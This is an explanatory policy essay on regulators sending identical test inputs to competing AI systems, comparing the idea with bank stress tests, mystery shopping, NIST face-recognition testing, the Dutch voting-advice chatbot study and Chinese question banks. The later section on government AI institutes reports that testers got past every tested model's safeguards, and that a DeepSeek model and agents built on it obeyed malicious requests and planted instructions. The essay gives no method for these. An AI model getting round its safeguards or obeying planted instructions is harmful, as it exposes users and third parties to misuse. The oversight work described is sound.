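# Should regulators send the same test inputs to competing AI systems?

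## What a common probe set is

A common probe set is a fixed collection of test inputs that a public authority sends, in identical form, to several competing AI systems to compare their answers. Regulators in other fields have long used this method. Bank supervisors test many banks against the same hypothetical recession, and consumer regulators send undercover customers with the same script to many firms. People who work on AI oversight disagree about how well the method applies to AI, and most of the disagreement is about details of how the tests work.

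Suppose a financial supervisor (a public authority that continuously oversees a group of firms) wants to know how banks' chatbots treat customers who are falling behind on payments. Its staff write one message: "I've missed two credit card payments and I can't make this month's either. What should I do?" They send it to ten banks' chatbots and save the replies. Six chatbots give the number of the bank's hardship team and the name of a free debt charity. Two offer a consolidation loan without saying what it costs. One asks for an account number and then repeats the question. One wrongly says that missed payments don't affect a credit record. The staff now have reason to contact four of the banks, without having seen any of the chatbots' code.

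The message is a probe, which is a single standardised input or scripted conversation that a tester sends to an AI system to see how it responds. Forty such messages, on topics such as fraud, bereavement and closing an account, would make a common probe set. Each probe goes to a deployed system, the product people use. That product consists of a base model, which is a general-purpose AI model that can underlie many products, plus the instructions, filters, tools and settings around it. The supervisor in the example has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the system's internals.

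The provider is the firm that offers the deployed system to users, here the bank, whether or not it built the base model. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority likewise holds firms responsible for AI services that third parties supply to them, while general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit. If a customer asked a general assistant the same question about missed payments, the authority would not oversee that system.

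Ten chatbots may run on fewer than ten base models. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 74% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI for customer support. OpenAI supplied models to 76% of firms, Google to 57% and Anthropic to 35%. These shares cover every use of AI in a firm, and many firms buy from several suppliers, so the figures don't show which model a given chatbot uses. The market looked less concentrated in an older survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), where the top three suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms reported. Two or three base models behind ten chatbots is still a realistic guess, and it affects how to interpret the replies. If four banks' chatbots give the same wrong answer, the cause may be a single fault in a base model they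 share. When two banks use the same base model but their chatbots answer differently, the difference probably comes from what each bank has built around the model.

A common probe set differs from a single audit, which examines one provider's system on its own and can go much deeper. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from four British regulators, distinguishes governance audits, which check a firm's policies and paperwork, from empirical audits, which measure inputs and outputs, and technical audits, which examine the data and code. Sending probes is empirical auditing. The regulators note that this can show that a system's outputs are bad but does not generally reveal why, and they suggest using it as a "first step" before a technical audit. In one of their examples, the Australian consumer regulator inspected the algorithms of Trivago,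 a hotel comparison site, and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions. Anyone with a browser could have noticed that the top hotel was not the cheapest, but the regulator had to inspect the algorithms to find the effect of commissions.

A single audit provides nothing to compare its findings with. An auditor who reads one bank's reply about missed payments has to decide whether it is poor by industry standards without knowing how other banks reply. Some writers regard the ability to make that comparison as the one advantage a supervisor has over everyone else.

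A public benchmark compares many systems on the same questions, but its tasks and scoring are published, so anyone, including developers, can practise on it. Testers also usually run it on base models, so the bank's own instructions and filters don't affect the score. A base model that does well on a personal finance exam may still be used in a chatbot whose instructions tell it to mention the consolidation loan first.

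Developers testing their own systems before release, by contrast, have excellent access, but they choose and grade the tests themselves and finish before the bank has added anything. Later changes can also make the results out of date. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that some firms retrain their models weekly or even daily, and that earlier performance figures may not hold afterwards. A supervisor's probes also describe the system only on the day of the test, but the supervisor can send them again.

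### How a supervisory stress test works

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a bad recession. Capital is, roughly, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. American supervisors ran the first large exercise of this kind in early 2009, during the financial crisis. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes its design. The programme covered all 19 domestic bank holding companies with assets above $100 billion, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

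Supervisors first wrote two paths for the economy. The baseline followed the average of professional forecasts. In the "more adverse" path, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and another 7% in 2010. Based on forecasters' past errors, the Federal Reserve estimated a roughly one in ten chance that unemployment would be at least that high. All 19 firms received the same two paths. Each then projected its losses over two years on securities and twelve categories of loans, along with its expected revenue. Supervisors gave the firms common ranges of loss rates as a guide, and a firm could depart from them with evidence that its loans were different.

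More than 150 supervisors, examiners, analysts and economists then reviewed the submissions, asked for more data, and applied their own quantitative methods to every bank. Because the scenario and methods were the same for all of them, a bank with unusually optimistic projections would stand out from the other 18.

The last step is to take the bank's starting capital, add revenue and reserves, subtract losses, and divide the result by the bank's assets, weighted for risk. The results paper, which the Federal Reserve (2009) issued under the same main title two weeks later, gives the totals for the 19 firms. They began with $837 billion of Tier 1 capital, the broader of the two measures used, had $363 billion of other resources, and stood to lose $599 billion in the adverse case. That leaves about $600 billion, or 7.7% of risk-weighted assets, above the target of 6%. Common equity, the narrower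 measure, starts at $412 billion and falls to about $176 billion, or 2.3%, against a target of 4%. Both results are rough because they ignore taxes, dividends and some accounting adjustments. Supervisors did the full calculation for each firm and found that ten of the 19 fell short, by $185 billion in total, nearly all of it in common equity. By the time of publication, asset sales, restructured capital and better revenue than the scenario assumed had already cut the shortfall to $75 billion.

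Supervisors have since taken over more of the work. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge describes the usual arrangement: the regulator provides the scenario, the bank provides data, and the regulator's own model computes the outcome. In the latest American round, the Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against the same severe global recession scenario, in which their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. The effect varied by bank; the ratio fell by 2.5 percentage points at Ally and 0.8 at American Express (Federal Reserve, 2026).

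A bank stress test is like the ten-chatbot example in that every firm faces the same scenario, but the results are obtained differently. Supervisors calculate the losses a bank would suffer from balance-sheet data the bank has handed over, so the result is only as accurate as the data and the model. With a probe, regulators observe the chatbot's actual reply about missed payments and don't have to model the chatbot to get it.

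The bank stress test has two strengths that a common probe set lacks. It covers all of a bank's major assets and sources of revenue, and it produces a capital ratio, which means the same thing at every bank. A set of forty probes covers only forty situations. Somebody also has to grade each written reply, and there is no standard measure, comparable to the capital ratio, of how helpful a system is to people in debt.

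### How mystery shopping works

Mystery shopping is the closer parallel. A trained tester poses as an ordinary customer, follows a script, and records what the firm's staff say and do. CGAP, which works on financial inclusion, counts web chats among the contacts a supervisor can test this way, and testing a web chat is very similar to probing a chatbot.

*The EBA Methodological Guide to Mystery Shopping* (2021), the European Banking Authority's guide for national supervisors in the European Union, includes a sample script. The shopper plays someone with little financial knowledge who earns €25,000 a year and wants to borrow €150,000 over 30 years for a house that costs €190,000. The shopper should talk about a loan to buy a house and avoid terms such as "mortgage credit". The shopper lets the employee explain the product before asking questions. If the employee hands over the standard information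 sheet without comment, the shopper asks what is important in it. If the annual percentage rate has not come up, the shopper brings it up. Near the end, the shopper asks whether the loan requires the bank's own life insurance, because the sample form treats making the loan conditional on other products as a breach.

Afterwards the shopper fills in a questionnaire, ideally with fewer than 30 questions. Most are factual, such as whether the employee volunteered the information, gave it on request, or did not give it at all, and whether the employee explained the sheet or merely presented it. The European Banking Authority prefers factual questions because it wants to know what the bank did, and questions about impressions mostly show how the shopper felt. Under its rules for visits, the bank gets no warning, and shoppers must not provoke or trick staff into a mistake. Shoppers ideally return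 at different hours and on different days so that one unusual visit does not decide the result.

In a coordinated European exercise, mystery shoppers tested 37 institutions on 340 occasions, 250 in person and 90 online, asking mostly about personal loans (European Banking Authority, *The EBA's recent mystery shopping exercise shows the value this tool adds*, 2023). Some institutions failed to provide information that the law requires before a contract. Others added their fees to the loan without the customer's explicit consent. Some details of the exercise varied by country to suit national law, so the tests were only approximately the same.

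Tests of chatbots can be standardized much more strictly than visits by mystery shoppers. Software can send an identical string of characters to ten banks within a minute, whereas two shoppers never use quite the same words and tone, and their script branches according to what the employee does. A shopper also meets only one employee out of hundreds, and a colleague might have done better. A chatbot serves every customer from the same system, so a fault found in one conversation may be present in thousands, and an update can remove or introduce it everywhere overnight.

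Common probe sets share one limit with mystery shopping. According to the European Banking Authority, identity checks and rules against signing contracts under false pretences restrict most mystery shopping to the stage before a contract is signed. Regulators would face the same problem with a chatbot that answers only logged-in customers, so they would struggle to test how it responds to someone who has missed payments.

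### The design choices

A supervisor who sends the same probes to many systems has to choose whether to announce the test or keep it covert. In a covert test, the tester appears to be an ordinary user, and mystery shopping depends on this. A stress test cannot be covert because the banks have to supply the data, and the Federal Reserve even publishes the scenario months before the results. AI probes can be run either way. A supervisor can ask each bank for a test account, which solves the login problem and makes it easy to send thousands of messages, or it can use the public chat window and see what the public sees.

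A regulator also has to decide whether to keep the probes fixed or refresh them. *Stress Testing* (Feldberg, 2024), a former Federal Reserve analyst's testimony to a committee of the US Congress, describes the stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American mortgage companies, faced from 2002 to 2008. Its central scenario was written into law. Their supervisor never adjusted its model, although mortgage lending was changing, and the tests went on showing strong capital until the companies failed. The Federal Reserve changes its numbers every year. Commercial property prices fell by 30% in the 2025 scenario and by 39% in the 2026 one. But changing the scenario makes results harder to compare across years. The Federal Reserve says capital fell less in 2026 than in 2025 partly because the banks had changed and partly because the scenario had. Refreshing the probes would likewise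 make it harder to compare a chatbot with itself a year earlier, though the regulator could still compare ten chatbots tested at the same time.

Regulators must also decide whether to name the firms they test. In 2009 the Federal Reserve openly departed from the practice of keeping examination findings confidential and published results for each of the 19 firms, because it believed that clarity would restore confidence. In announcing its 2023 exercise, the European Banking Authority said that some institutions had behaved inadequately but did not name them. Judge explains that supervisors do not like to reveal bad news about a bank unless they can contain the fallout. In 2009 they could, because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise money elsewhere. This reason for silence looks much weaker for AI probes, since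 revealing a chatbot's bad reply is unlikely to start a bank run.

Feldberg distinguishes between publishing a test's results and publishing the test itself. He worries more about the second, since banks that know too much about the test can tune themselves to it. Five of the seven jurisdictions he compares publish their scenarios, but only the United States publishes the loss rates it applies to each type of asset. With chatbots, it is harder to publish the results without also publishing the test. A supervisor who names the bank whose chatbot gave the wrong answer about credit records must either show the exchange or ask the public to trust its grading. Showing the exchange reveals the question to every other bank.

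## Tests public authorities have already run, and their legal powers

The closest published example of a common set of test inputs for chatbots comes from the Netherlands. In October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test in which it asked four chatbots for voting advice. Other public bodies have tested AI systems for longer and on a larger scale, mostly with the developers' cooperation.

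### The Dutch voting-advice study

The authority had seen press reports about people who asked chatbots whom to vote for and got slanted or wrong answers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), its periodic review of AI risks, also notes that 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 use chatbots for news, against 5% of the whole population. In a survey described in University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), respondents under 35 were the most open to voting advice from AI, and 17.2% of them said they were likely to ask for it, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

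The authority's staff built fictitious voters from the policy statements in two established online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. These aids ask a voter 30 questions and then work out which party agrees with the voter most (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). Each fictitious voter had opinions that matched those of a particular party. Staff gave these profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (made by the French company Mistral), asked each chatbot for its top three parties, and checked whether the advice fitted the party behind the profile.

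This design gave the authority an answer key, which the forty probes about debt and bereavement would lack. If a profile contains the positions of the Christian Democrats, a centre party, that party should appear at or near the top, so nobody has to judge whether the reply was helpful.

The chatbots did badly, putting either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, according to the authority's press release (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). For one chatbot the figure was above 80%. Fifteen parties held seats at the time (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025). If the profiles were spread evenly over the fifteen and every chatbot had put the matching party first, those two would have come first about 13% of the time. Centrist parties had an equal share of the profiles, so the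 profiles don't explain the result (Firstpost, *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*).

The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for most progressive profiles and the PVV for most conservative ones, and almost never recommended the parties in between. The authority called this a vacuum cleaner effect. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien add that the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB hardly ever appeared, even for profiles that matched them directly. JA21, a fairly new right-wing party, appeared surprisingly often.

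News outlets reported different numbers of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500, whereas Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000. The authority's 2026 review gives no count. Both figures could be right if staff built 100 profiles per party from each of the two voting aids and Al Jazeera counted only one aid, but that is a guess. Either number is far too large for chance to explain the gap between 13% and 56%.

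A better reason for caution is that a real voter is unlikely to type out a full set of policy positions, and might get different advice after mentioning only rents and immigration. However, the press release states that the two parties dominated whatever the user's question or command, which suggests that the wording made little difference. The authority's review also does not specify whether staff used the public apps or the interfaces that the firms sell to software developers, or whether the firms knew about the test.

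Sending the same profiles to all four chatbots showed that the distortion was common to products from four competing firms, and that one of the four had it much worse than the average. The test could not show why. The authority said that the bots were not deliberately biased and that the faults came from how chatbots work, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model which predicts likely words may pick the safest-looking party at the right end of the spectrum. That is plausible, but the test cannot distinguish it from other explanations, such as the amount of press coverage each party gets, and JA21's good showing fits neither explanation well.

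The authority passed its findings to the European Commission. Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*, argued that the findings could expose the three companies to claims that they had broken the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Dutch interior ministry also opened talks with the large chatbot providers in response to the findings, according to a briefing for the minister, Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

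Providers had already promised measures to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but the authority found that these measures often failed. Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to decline such requests, as they do when someone asks for help with an improvised weapon. Checking for refusals would take a supervisor very little effort, since a refusal is much easier to grade than a ranking of parties.

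The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026. This time it tested five chatbots, adding Anthropic's Claude, and fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party, according to Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*. This was a serious failure because local parties matter a great deal in Dutch municipal politics. It was a different failure from the one in October, so the second round doesn't show whether the four original chatbots had become better at telling national parties apart.

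In November 2026 the same authority advised consumers against buying AI camera glasses for general use. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reports that during a staged resuscitation, one pair wrongly indicated that an ambulance was coming. A staged emergency is also a scripted probe, with a person acting out the input. In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a covert test in which Congress's audit office gave each of four platforms one of two scenarios, so the platforms did not all receive the same inputs. The office reported the results using letters in place of the platforms' names.

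### Face recognition and the sealed exam

The longest-running similar tests are of face recognition software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, has tested commercial products since 2000 and has accepted submissions on a rolling basis since 2017. Developers send NIST a compiled program that fits a standard interface, but they don't have to hand over the source code. NIST staff run the program on their own computers, using photographs the developers never see, including visa photos, police mugshots and pictures taken at border crossings.

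Taking part is voluntary, so developers always know about the test, but they can't study the photographs it uses. NIST also limits how often a developer may resubmit, which makes it harder to learn about the photographs by trial and error.

Comparing face recognition programs fairly takes more than giving them identical photographs. A program can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. A developer can make either error rarer, but the other more common, by changing how similar two faces must be to count as a match. NIST therefore adjusts that threshold for each program until all of them wrongly match strangers at the same rate, such as one in a million comparisons, and then compares how often each program fails to recognise the right person. Chatbots involve a similar trade-off between answering harmful questions and refusing harmless ones, but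 testers cannot adjust a similar threshold to make ten banks' chatbots equally cautious before comparing them.

The best-known result comes from a 2019 NIST study of demographic differences in face recognition, in which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Many algorithms wrongly matched strangers far more often in some groups than in others, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In one-to-one matching, false matches were generally more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, but a number of algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. An auditor who tested only one American product could easily have concluded that the gap was a general limit of the technology.

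The study also shows that a voluntary programme leaves gaps. Amazon had not submitted its algorithm, although it was selling face recognition to police forces at the time. NIST's results also cover only the software that developers submit, which may differ from the version their customers use. The Dutch authority, by contrast, was interested in publicly available products.

NIST doesn't punish anyone for a poor score, but other agencies can use its results. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias and among the most accurate on the market. The commission cited NIST's public test results for algorithms the company had submitted years earlier. The algorithms were not in the top hundred, and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision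 agreed to stop making such claims without proper evidence.

### China's question banks

China has gone furthest in requiring AI systems to answer test questions before they enter the market. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public there must pass a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The requirements first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted the approach and took effect in November 2025.

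Under the 2024 document, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. For an assessment, the provider draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random and must get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The provider must also keep two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the service should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The service must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

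The second refusal test prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that declines to discuss anything difficult. Its bank has to include questions about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a model that refuses to answer whenever the government is mentioned would fail.

The document also tells providers to keep their banks up to date and recommends updating them at least monthly. By comparison, the Federal Reserve changes its stress tests only once a year.

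These question banks share pass marks, but they are not a common probe set. Each provider writes its own questions, and may run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Two companies that both score 93% may have answered questions of very different difficulty. Knowing that each passed its own exam therefore gives the regulator a weak basis for saying which service is safer.

Officials also ask their own questions. McMorrow and Hu reported in the *Financial Times* (2024) that the regulator's staff put large batches of questions to companies' models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company told them that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation and had to ask its peers what had gone wrong. This practice is closer to a supervisor's common set of test inputs, and the employee's account illustrates how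 soon firms start to share information about such tests. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so many firms were in a position to do so.

Much of China's list concerns political speech that a democratic government would have no business restricting. The method works equally well for enforcing such restrictions and for other kinds of testing, so anyone who wants regulators elsewhere to adopt it should expect arguments about who chooses the questions. The Dutch authority avoided most of that argument by taking its statements from voting aids that the Dutch public already used.

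### The government AI institutes

Britain and the United States both have government institutes that test advanced AI models. The British one, founded in 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute, published results in May 2024 for five publicly available language models, which it identified by colour instead of name. It gave the models the same sets of tasks, including several hundred expert-written questions on chemistry and biology and a series of computer security challenges. It also found that all five models were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards.

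This was a common probe set in most respects, since a public body asked the models the same questions and compared them side by side. But it tested the models, not the products that banks and other firms build on them. The institute also has no power to order changes, so its influence depends on developers wanting to hear about their models' weaknesses and on a good working relationship with them.

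That relationship has given the institute unusual access. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 advanced models, some of them before release. It had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort this took had grown sharply. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A supervisor who recorded only pass or fail would have failed both models and missed the improvement.

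The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to NIST. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. It and the British institute then tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was an audit of one model, with a few others included as reference points.

The American institute's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in autumn 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another test, software agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on the leading American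 models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the institute could download them and run the tests on its own servers without needing the company's permission or knowledge. It tested the closed American models through their developers' interfaces. This difference in access may have made the comparison uneven, but it can't fully explain a gap of 94% to 8%. Still, DeepSeek's own app might have had filters that the downloaded model did not.

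Political influence is a more serious concern. The Trump administration's AI plan had told the institute to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The figures may be sound, but when a government compares its own country's companies with foreign rivals, outsiders have good reason to want to see how it chose the tests.

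### Legal powers to test

Outside China, none of these tests required much legal power. Developers volunteered their software to NIST, the institutes gained access to models by agreement or by downloading them, and anyone in the Netherlands could put election questions to Le Chat. Legal powers start to matter when a supervisor wants to test unwilling firms or use the answers against them.

The clearest powers come from older European laws on products and consumers. The EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities requires each national authority to have the power to make test purchases of goods or services, under a cover identity where necessary, and to examine them. The 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets product safety authorities acquire samples under a cover identity, inspect them, and take them apart to see how they work.

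The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the second of these laws to AI systems. National market surveillance authorities may use that law's sampling power on AI systems, and may do so remotely, which is important because testing a chatbot doesn't require an in-person visit. For high-risk systems, they can also demand documents, training data and, under stricter conditions, source code.

Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may evaluate a model when a company has not supplied enough information to judge compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk. It can request access through the developer's interface and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Because the company learns of the test from the request, this power suits a deep audit of one model better than a covert comparison of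 several. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

The AI Office also supervises systems whose provider built the underlying model, including all four chatbots in the Dutch study. It was therefore better placed to act on the results than the authority that ran the test, which helps to explain why that authority sent its findings to Brussels.

This division between testing and enforcing is common in Europe. The review by the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a case about Meta's recommendation algorithms in which two Dutch regulators had no jurisdiction. Meta has its European base in Ireland, and its platforms are so large that the Commission shares responsibility for them. A campaign group had to take Meta to court instead. The authority also rated Dutch progress on powers to supervise AI as insufficient, and complained that many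 member states were far behind schedule in appointing supervisors.

The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone parts of the Act, and lawmakers have since delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026) gives December 2027 as the date from which certain organisations must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights.

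It is doubtful whether those duties will cover a general chatbot that happens to give voting advice. The Act treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, and OpenAI would presumably reply that it intends no such thing. The Dutch interior minister seemed to recognise this gap, saying in answers to parliament published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette, that national law did not yet give enough control over other AI chatbots that people use as voting aids. The ministry was therefore relying on talks with providers and on public awareness. It went further in an internal briefing, which stated that it had no means to ban or regulate AI voting aids at all.

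British financial supervisors are in a stronger position, at least for the ten banks' chatbots in the earlier example. In the mystery shopping section of its handbook, the Financial Conduct Authority tells firms that its representatives may approach them as if they were ordinary retail customers. It says it may do this to examine one practice across a range of firms or to examine a particular firm that worries it. The first use is effectively a common probe set. The authority also justifies covert testing on the grounds that it is often hard to establish afterwards what a firm said to a genuine customer. It wrote this with phone calls and meetings in mind, but the reasoning applies fairly well to chatbots too.

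Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can require a service to carry out a test or demonstration while Ofcom's staff watch remotely. They can see how an algorithm behaves in real time, including for logged-in users, which an outsider with a public account may never see. A service that refuses risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

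Ofcom could order the same test at several companies to compare them, but each would know exactly what the test was. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and for platforms where users see each other's posts, so it fits some chatbots poorly.

### Terms of use

Providers' terms of use obstruct testing even by a supervisor with a clear legal power. OpenAI's terms have forbidden users to extract output automatically or to bypass the protections on its services. A tester who uses a script to collect output from the public version of ChatGPT breaks the first rule, and one who tests its safeguards may break the second. The company can then close the account, whether or not it knows that the user works for a regulator.

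Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that such terms discourage independent researchers from looking for faults. They wanted developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which examined how chatbots answered questions about state elections in 2024, says that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on chatbots other than Microsoft Copilot. It could do more with Copilot, and reports that it helped make Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German substantially more reliable.

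Unlike a campaign group, a public authority may have a statutory power to buy a service under a cover identity, and a company's standard terms should not be able to take that power away. The Dutch authority's position is less certain because it ran its study as the coordinator of AI oversight, not as part of an enforcement action. Even with a legal right to test, an authority would not automatically get a suspended account back, and it would have to reveal its identity to complain.

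A small probe set can avoid most of the trouble. Forty probes sent to ten chatbots make 400 messages, which a few staff could type by hand in a week, like any other customers. Even at the lower count of 1,500 profiles, the Dutch study would have needed 6,000 requests across four chatbots, which is hardly practical without automation. Parliaments could require providers to exempt supervisors' accounts from their terms, but providers can only exempt accounts they know about, so the test would no longer be covert.

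## Three views on who should test deployed AI systems

A supervisor with the legal power to test a chatbot may still be the wrong body to do it. Public debate about this in Britain through 2026 focused mostly on banks. Some people want a public body to ask every system the same questions. Others want auditors to study one system at a time, with access to its internals. Ministers would leave most of the testing to the firms, perhaps with help from outside assessors. Hardly anyone wants only one kind of testing, so the disagreement is mainly about which kind to rely on most.

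### The case for common tests by a public body

Supervisors know less about a bank than the bank does. Til Schuermann, a former official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who now works for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, argued in February 2026 that supervisors do have one important advantage, because they can compare banks with each other and the banks cannot. He thinks stress tests use that advantage well, because every bank takes the same test at the same time.

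Schuermann adds that a supervisor can estimate losses on commercial property loans from many banks' records, while each bank has only its own, so the supervisor's estimate is probably more robust. He also observes that banks tend to be more optimistic than supervisors about how well they would survive a shock. The banks would say that supervisors are too gloomy, and Schuermann doesn't try to settle who is right. He wants both sides to build models, and treats the two answers as a range that should contain the most plausible outcome.

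Schuermann was writing about capital, and only part of his argument applies to chatbots. A bank does know more about its own chatbot than any supervisor does, since it wrote the instructions and can read the conversations. But a supervisor has much less of an advantage in comparing chatbots than in comparing loan books, which are confidential. Anyone can type a question into a rival bank's public chat window, just as a newspaper could have run the Dutch election test.

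Supervisors keep an advantage over newspapers in testing chatbots that answer only logged-in customers, because a newspaper would need an account at every bank. They can also do more with the results than a newspaper, which can only publish them. David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority gave members of parliament an example in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The authority told firms that they were not explaining savings options clearly enough, and many customers then moved from instant-access accounts to notice accounts. The authority achieved this without enforcement action.

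The most prominent British call for common tests came from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which oversees the Treasury and the financial regulators. *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the committee's report, recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority carry out AI-specific stress tests. The committee had heard from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. When an MP asked whether the Bank had made contingency plans for a market crash driven by AI, Hall said that it had already run a stress test of the whole market, though not about AI. He said the Bank could use an AI scenario in a future round, and that this "could be pretty valuable".

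Hall worried that one kind of trading model could become so successful that nearly every trader would adopt it or leave the market. Prices would become very efficient until a shock that the models had not predicted, when all the traders would try to sell at once. He compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had a very good model but collapsed in 1998 after Russia defaulted on its debt.

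The committee's proposed stress test differs from a common probe set because it would measure whether financial firms can withstand a shock caused by AI. A bank could pass and still have a chatbot that gives customers false information about their credit records. Under both proposals, though, supervisors would look for problems before they reach the public.

The committee accused the authorities of waiting to see what happens. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf. She agreed that stress tests are valuable and listed work under way, including AI scenarios for tests of how well financial firms cope with cyber attacks and technical failures. The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when many agents would make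 the same trades at once. These simulations are fairly close to a common probe set, but Breeden gives no indication that they will include the agents firms actually use.

Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, proposes in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* that a supervisor's AI be linked directly to private firms' AI systems so that the supervisor can test them. The supervisor's AI would send inputs to the firms' systems and examine the responses, in effect checking whether standard inputs produce reasonable outputs. A central bank could also add up many firms' responses to the same imagined shock to see whether the firms would all sell.

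He first argues that supervisors should stop insisting that banks explain how their AI systems reach decisions, because banks cannot do so. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023), an earlier paper he co-wrote, called such explanations essential. He now also argues that fines and lost bonuses do not deter an algorithm, and that a crisis that once took days could take minutes, leaving no time for a traditional examination. Supervisors can still observe what the systems do, even without explanations or effective penalties.

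The point about penalties seems overstated. A fine can't deter an algorithm, but the bank that deployed it cares about fines and can switch it off. Danielsson's proposal doesn't depend on that point, because if explanations are unreliable, testing behaviour is useful whether or not fines still work.

His own research raises a more serious difficulty. Danielsson and Uthemann expect supervisors and banks to buy their AI from the same few companies. If a bank's system recommends something harmful, a supervisor's system built on the same model may fail to flag it. They advise authorities to use several systems from different vendors, trained on different data. The same problem arises if a supervisor uses AI to grade chatbots' replies. Staff can read the 400 replies they would get by sending forty probes to each of ten banks, but not everything that passes through a permanent link between machines.

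Money and staff are another problem. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warned that supervisors have fewer resources than the private sector, compete with it for scarce experts, and will probably fall further behind. Supporters of common tests can reasonably reply that sending one message to ten chatbots and noticing an answer that differs from the rest takes far less expertise than finding out how each chatbot works.

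They have more trouble explaining how a supervisor would know what to ask. Schuermann sees this problem in bank stress tests. The main American scenario in 2023 was a recession with falling interest rates, while central banks were in fact raising rates steeply. The scenario therefore didn't show supervisors or banks how the banks would cope with rising rates. Schuermann recommends using three to five scenarios. Nobody has a comparable number for chatbots, which can fail in many more ways than interest rates can move. If ten chatbots pass all forty probes, the supervisor may feel reassured, without good reason, about situations the probes didn't cover.

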